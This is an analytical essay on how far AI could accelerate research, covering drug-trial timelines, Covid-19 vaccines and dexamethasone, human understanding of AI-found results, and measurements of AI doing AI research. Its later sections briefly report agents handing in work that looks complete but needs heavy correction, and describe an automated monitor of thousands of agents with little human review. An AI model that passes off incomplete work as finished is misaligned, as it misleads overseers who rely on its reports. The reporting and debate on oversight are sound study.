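A successful drug spent about 10.5 years between its first trial and approval in 2011–2020, according to *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases*. Phase 1 trials, which mainly test safety, took 2.3 years. Phase 2 trials, which first test whether the drug works, took 3.6 years. The larger phase 3 trials took 3.3 years, and regulatory review took 1.3. For the laboratory stage, *Research and development investments for biologics independently developed by US biotechnology startups* reports a median of 5.1 years between a company's first funding and its first trial, in a sample of only nine companies.

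| Stage | Rough length | What mainly sets the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory and animal work | 5 years | Biology and funding |
| Trials | 9 years | Biology, recruitment and rules |
| Approval | 1 year | Rules |
| Uptake by half of patients | 15 years | Habit |

The total of 30 years is only an illustration, because it comes from adding these figures together, a practice that Morris and colleagues criticised. By the delay formula, instant laboratory work would speed up the whole path 1.2 times, instant approval 1.03 times, and instant uptake 2 times. If all three were instant, the nine years of trials would remain and the speed-up would be 3.3 times. A tenfold speed-up would require trials to take three years or less, even if everything else were instant.

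Researchers don't have to wait for doctors to adopt a result before building on it, so the time from one project to the next is shorter. If the next project can start once the trials are over, that time is 14 years, and making the laboratory work instant would speed up the sequence 1.56 times.

Biology sets a minimum time for some of these steps. In Blekhman's example, mice must grow old before an experiment on them yields its first useful result. Other delays come from rules and could be shorter. *Clinical development and marketing application review times for novel orphan-designated drugs* found that clinical development of drugs for rare diseases took 7.2 years in certain US fast-track programmes and 8.2 years outside them. Accelerated approval, which regulators can grant on earlier evidence, saves about three years. Both comparisons probably overstate how much time these programmes save,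 because regulators reserve them for promising drugs.

Habit also slows research before it reaches doctors. In a study of AIDS trials from 1986 to 1996 that Morris and colleagues include, the median time from registration was 2.6 years to completion and 5.5 years to journal publication, so reporting the results took about as long as running the trial.

AI has so far helped most with the laboratory stage. Blekhman describes Robin, an AI system from the nonprofit FutureHouse that proposed a treatment for a leading cause of blindness after hours of work that normally takes weeks or months. One of Blekhman's readers noticed that the laboratory then replaced the materials Robin had asked for with ones it could get faster. The startup Capable announced in 2026 that it could go from an AI-led drug design to experimental data in 24 hours. Only one of the six parts of its system designs drugs, and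 Capable also built its own animal facility, got its protocols approved in advance and kept vets on standby. This is good evidence that a company can shorten the laboratory stage if it reorganises everything around the AI, but the resulting drugs must still go through the same trials.

### Covid-19 vaccines

Trials can go much faster than usual. Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the new coronavirus on 11 January 2020, and by the end of December European regulators had approved BioNTech and Pfizer's vaccine. *Factors associated with acceleration of clinical development for infectious diseases* puts its clinical development at eight months, about 11 times faster than the median of 7.3 years for infectious-disease medicines.

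In *From COVID-19 research to vaccine application*, Hanney, Wooding and colleagues (2020) asked how the path from research to use might take 17 months instead of 17 years. They were writing in June 2020, before any COVID-19 vaccine had been shown to work. They identified four ways to save time: spending more, running stages in parallel, accepting more risk and improving procedures. The company Inovio, for instance, continued animal studies during its first human trial. An Australian laboratory took a couple of months to finish animal work that usually takes one or two years. Public and charitable funders took on some of the losses companies would face if a vaccine failed.

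The eight months leave out a lot of earlier science. Oxford University's team and Inovio had been working on vaccines against MERS, a related disease, and could adapt them. Covid-19 was also so common that researchers soon had enough infections to compare vaccinated and unvaccinated volunteers, whereas a trial of a drug for a slow disease has to wait for patients to get worse.

Hanney and colleagues doubt that some of these conditions will return. Nearly every government had the same top priority. Lockdowns had closed many other laboratories, so moving people and money to vaccines delayed little other research. In normal times, so many projects need grants and ethics decisions that they have to queue.

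### Dexamethasone in British hospitals

Hospitals took up dexamethasone as a Covid-19 treatment almost as quickly as scientists could test it. Doctors had used this cheap steroid for decades, but early in 2020 official advice was against giving steroids to Covid-19 patients, partly because they had seemed to do harm in related diseases.

The RECOVERY trial began in British hospitals in March. It tested several treatments at once in 176 National Health Service organisations, according to *Dexamethasone Treatment for Covid-19, a Curious Precedent Highlighting a Regulatory Gap*. An independent committee checked the results as they came in, and the organisers could drop or add treatments during the trial. *The signal pathways and treatment of cytokine storm in COVID-19* reports that the trial enrolled about 15% of all Covid-19 patients in UK hospitals. It compared 2,104 patients on dexamethasone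 with 4,321 who received usual care. The drug cut deaths by a third among patients on ventilators and by a fifth among those receiving only oxygen.

The organisers announced this on 16 June 2020, and UK guidelines changed the same day. Närhi, Moonesinghe and colleagues (2022), in *Implementation of corticosteroids in treatment of COVID-19*, tracked steroid use in 237 hospitals. In the week before the announcement, 27.5% of patients on oxygen received a steroid. The share rose immediately by about 20 percentage points and reached 75% to 80% by January 2021. At Balas and Boren's average rate, a 50-point rise would have taken nearly 16 years instead of seven months.

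*A learning health system approach to the COVID‐19 pandemic* reports that doctors in 22 American hospitals began using dexamethasone widely around the time the results appeared as a preprint. It found that later publication in a peer-reviewed journal made no further difference.

Uptake still varied with age. Among British patients with moderate or severe illness, 87% of those under 50 received a steroid, compared with 70% of those aged 80 or over. Närhi and colleagues could not tell how much of this gap came from sound medical judgement and how much from unequal care.

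Much of the usual delay in uptake is therefore avoidable. Dexamethasone, like tetracycline in the 1950s, required no new skills. Doctors also had desperately ill patients and no other drug that a trial had shown to save lives. A treatment that needs new equipment, or that prevents an illness decades later, has neither advantage.

### Could thousands of treatments move this fast?

Patients would run short first. The dexamethasone comparison involved 6,425 people, so testing 1,000 treatments separately on that scale would take 6.4 million. Trials like RECOVERY need fewer because several treatments can share one comparison group, but 1,000 treatment groups the size of the dexamethasone group would still need 2.1 million people. Tomašev and colleagues expect AI to help somewhat with finding and keeping volunteers, but they think the gains may be limited because some communities distrust medical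 research and many people live far from a trial site.

AI could do more by choosing better drugs to test. About 90% of vaccine candidates fail at some point. If half of them succeeded instead of a tenth, the same number of trials would produce five times as many vaccines. Drugs with larger benefits would also need smaller trials, since doubling the size of the effect generally cuts the number of patients needed to about a quarter. This supports Amodei's argument that trials are slow mainly because most new drugs barely work.

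Hospitals would also have to keep up with new results. The committee that advised the 22 American hospitals on treating Covid-19 issued 45 versions of its guidance in just over 14 months. No hospital could give hundreds of diseases that much attention with its present staff. In 2000 a general physician already had to look through 19 articles a day to follow the relevant journals.

Software can take over part of this work. Balas and Boren describe a combined analysis of 33 studies in which reminding doctors about preventive care at the right moment led them to provide it about 13% more often. An AI system that reads new trials and applies them to the patient a doctor is seeing could do much more than these simple reminders, if the hospital trusts it enough to act on its advice.

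## Can research advance without people understanding it?

If AI systems can build on each other's results and check them reliably, research no longer has to wait for people at every step. In the earlier example, absorption and adoption took three of the five years, so instant discovery gave a speed-up factor of only 1.67. If machines also check results instantly and people have to absorb and adopt only half of them before the next step, the factor rises to 3.3, or to 10 if people have to absorb and adopt only one in six.

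How often research has to wait depends partly on what AI can do and partly on what people want from science.

### Two accounts of progress

The philosopher Alexander Bird argues that science progresses by accumulating knowledge. Finnur Dellsén argues that it progresses when scientists grasp how to correctly explain or predict more of the world. Hoda Heidari and Aydin Mohseni of Carnegie Mellon University side with Dellsén in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, published in October 2026.

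People can gain knowledge by trusting a reliable source, but they have to work out an understanding for themselves. A mathematician who hears that Lean has accepted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis knows that the hypothesis is true, but not why.

The same year of research can look very different on the two accounts. Suppose a field used to establish 100 results a year, and its members understood all of them. With AI, the field now establishes 1,000 results a year, and people can understand 150 of them.

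| | Before AI | With AI | Speed-up factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results established per year | 100 | 1,000 | 10 |
| Results understood per year | 100 | 150 | 1.5 |

After five years, 4,250 results would be waiting for someone to understand them, and understanding them all would take 28 years at that pace. This backlog matters less if people start with the most important results, or if one explanation covers many of them. Dellsén also counts better prediction as progress, so by his account a biologist who learns to predict protein structures with AlphaFold may have made some progress. Heidari and Mohseni set a stricter standard. They want scientists to be able to explain a result, challenge it and continue their work without depending on one particular AI system.

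Which measure is better depends on the purpose. A patient mainly needs a treatment that works, but a researcher trying to find out why it fails in some patients needs to understand it.

### Keeping track of what nobody understands

Heidari and Mohseni assume that AI is more accurate, less biased and more efficient than people at the core tasks of science, so their argument doesn't rely on AI's current mistakes. They still argue that researchers should delegate a task only if the scientific community can understand, defend and contest the resulting claims, and keeps the skills to do so. They also want people to decide which questions matter and what the findings mean.

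They expect AI to verify findings faster than people can understand them, and they propose four rules for managing the gap:

- Authors who report an AI-found result state whether any person can explain why it holds.
- Authors whose argument relies on a finding that nobody understands say so.
- Funders pay for the work of explaining such findings, and institutions give credit for it.
- Researchers first explain the findings whose failure would be costly or hard to reverse, those that many other findings depend on, and those that bear on what people should pursue.

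These rules let research continue before anyone understands the last result. But the warnings could soon become so common that they stop being useful. Suppose nobody can explain one in five new findings, and each finding depends on the one before. Only about 11% of ten-step chains would consist entirely of findings that people understand. The fourth rule would matter most in that case, because it tells researchers where to start.

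### Anaesthesia, lithium and the cost of delay

If AI could find a cure years sooner, waiting for people to understand the research would lead to more deaths. Heidari and Mohseni reply that doctors can use a treatment that has passed its trials while scientists work on explaining it. Doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without a complete account of how it works, and they still use lithium, a psychiatric drug, without one.

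These examples show that patients can benefit from a drug before anyone can explain how it works. They are weaker evidence that a long line of research can advance without explanations, because doctors learned how to use both drugs through many years of experience, and researchers who build one unexplained result on another may have no such experience to guide them.

Heidari and Mohseni add that a society that doesn't understand its treatments is less able to foresee and correct problems. In the extreme, they argue, human survival depends on people being able to repair or replace the systems they rely on. They admit that seeking explanations still has a cost, because money spent explaining a treatment that already works can't pay for finding a new one.

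They also allow an exception for research so urgent that AI should do all the investigation and interpretation. The stakes must be exceptional, the people affected or their representatives must agree through a democratic process, and researchers must disclose what they have done and give the results priority for later explanation. The second condition could cause the delay that the exception is meant to avoid. BenevolentAI needed only weeks to find baricitinib, and a democratic decision on whether to skip understanding the results could easily have taken longer. Governments would probably have to agree in advance which emergencies qualify.

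### Trusting experts and trusting machines

Scientists have always relied on work they can't explain. Few physicists can derive all the results their instruments depend on. The philosopher Ortmann, whom Heidari and Mohseni cite, argues that scientists can rely on AI in the same way once they have established that it is reliable.

Heidari and Mohseni answer that when a physicist trusts another expert, at least one person understands the result and others can question that person. Mathematicians faced a similar problem in the 1970s, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any map. A computer had checked more cases than anyone could read. Mathematicians came to accept the proof partly because people had designed its strategy and understood the program. Some AI proofs may have no strategy that any person understands.

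But scientists can question an AI system too, and they will come to understand the result if its answers are good enough. Heidari and Mohseni object that understanding held only by a machine doesn't serve human ends. Their objection depends heavily on their view that science exists to give people understanding, which someone who agrees with Bird need not accept.

Heidari and Mohseni's practical argument is stronger. An AI system that has been accurate so far may fail in a new area or pursue aims that people don't share, so people need a way to check it that doesn't rely entirely on the system itself. They accept that this argument would be weaker if people could verify that AI shared their aims.

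Celik and Al-Hashimi likewise argue that agreement among AI models is not independent verification. They call the checks that researchers have not yet done on claims already in use "verification debt". Delaying these checks can slow research later, because an error found after ten further steps may invalidate all ten. Mathematicians can largely avoid this problem by checking proofs with software such as Lean, but most sciences have no equivalent tool.

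People may also lose the ability to check results. Heidari and Mohseni cite an experiment in which people who learned a new programming library with AI help later understood it less well, and were worse at finding bugs, than people who learned it without AI. The AI help did not save a significant amount of time.

### How much AI research AI already does

Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Claude "led" a task if it could complete most of it from a high-level instruction while a person supervised. None of the measured work was fully autonomous. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no standard method for such estimates and that using AI to evaluate AI's work carries risks, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26%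 of its AI R&D work*.

OpenAI measured how much time agents spent working and found that by mid-August its research organisation was running 3.1 agent workdays for every eight hours of human work, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). In June, agents were still working less time than people. The figure doesn't measure how much the agents achieved, and they rarely did high-level planning.

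A newer report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, better shows what agents can finish alone. It estimates that in October they completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Some of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers hand over, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026).

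Agents that succeed at 35% of tasks are still far from doing research autonomously. If a project needed five such tasks in a row, agents would finish it without help about 0.5% of the time, assuming one attempt at each task and that success on one did not affect the next. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* reports that agents can also hand in work that looks complete but needs a lot of correction.

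People still supply most of the important ideas, though this may be changing. For GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, the researchers responsible for the first stage of training credited people with every central idea. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some of them said they had developed ideas while talking with Codex, the company's coding agent. One said an idea had begun to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Another researcher was not confident that people would keep their lead for long, Infobae reports.

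### Has it made AI research faster?

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. It concluded in November that the company's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The speedup could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR roughly estimated that 80% of the acceleration came from using AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't properly check these conclusions.

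Even so, the estimate suggests that people also became faster at the tasks they still led. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and everything else took as long as before, Amdahl's law would give a speed-up of only 1.35 times rather than a doubling, though shares of work are not exactly shares of time. Anthropic's staff similarly told METR that AI was helping mainly as an assistant.

In informal polls, staff estimated that the newest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. Infobae reports that METR gave these answers very little weight, partly because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor. Delays in other steps could explain the gap between 12 and 2, but the staff may instead have overestimated their gains.

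### Agents left to do research alone

Agents' limits are clearer in tests of independent research. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kirgis, Kapoor, Schwartz and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the main research questions from two unpublished papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars to spend on computing and AI use. The researchers who wrote those papers then reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both.

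The agents proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers but quickly dropped them on the basis of poor or artificial data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within a day and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. When their own AI reviewers pointed out many of the problems that the experts later raised, the agents added caveats instead of trying something new. Both agents finished with more than half their budget for AI use unspent.

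The study covers only two papers. The reviewers knew that AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach to the question. A reader pointed out that some of the failures, such as poor budgeting, may come from the software that directed the agents rather than the underlying models. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that several members of their team were already known for doubting that AI would soon improve itself explosively, and they sought out collaborators who did not all share that view.

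AI companies can still make rapid progress internally despite these failures. Agents do best when they can measure whether a change worked, and they can do this for much of the work of improving an AI system. METR's estimate also covers well-defined tasks. Proof checkers give AI the same advantage in mathematics. Fields without such a test will probably need people's judgement for longer, but better agents could reduce that need.

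### Choosing the questions

Jedlička (2026) argues in *Quo Vadis?* that scientists' role can already shrink largely to setting an objective, then prompting and supervising an AI system.

AI may also take over some of the choosing. Anthropic tested whether Claude could pick a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real projects. Claude scored 51% in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. But choosing the next step in a project is easier than deciding which projects are worth doing.

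Heidari and Mohseni think people should keep the larger decisions even if an AI system knew their values perfectly. They compare this to an election, which citizens would still need to hold even if a machine could predict the result with certainty. On this view, society should choose to keep human control over questions, whatever AI can do. That control need not slow research much, because one decision can set thousands of agents to work for months, and Heidari and Mohseni would let people delegate routine choices.

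### Laboratories and responsibility

The shortage of people to run experiments may be temporary, because robots can already carry out some experiments that AI designs. But someone has to build and pay for the laboratories, and some trials would still take years. DeBardeleben's scarcity inversion would therefore continue in experimental fields even if no person had to understand the results. Rules about experimenting on people also limit research. Societies can change these rules, though they have good reasons to be careful.

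Responsibility is much more clearly a choice. Heidari and Mohseni point out that communities decide whom to hold responsible, and have changed their minds before. Current AI systems can't lose their reputation or face professional sanctions, although their developers can. For now, Heidari and Mohseni want a named person to answer for each conclusion, give reasons for accepting it and have real power to reject it. They don't require that person to have come up with every idea. Heidari discloses that Claude suggested the wording of their test for delegating work to AI, and that she adopted it with minor changes.

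The time this takes depends on how much people insist on examining. In August Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working at any one time on its most-used internal platform. Mint reports that an automated monitor flagged roughly 100,000 records of their work each week for further automated review, and that people looked at about 50. This system checks for dangerous behaviour rather than bad science, but it shows that people can supervise machines without slowing them down if other machines do nearly all the checking.

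Meeting Heidari and Mohseni's standard would take far more time. If a laboratory director spent just one working day examining each of 1,000 AI results, this would take more than four years. The laboratory could hire more experts to share the work or let the director sign for results that nobody there can explain.
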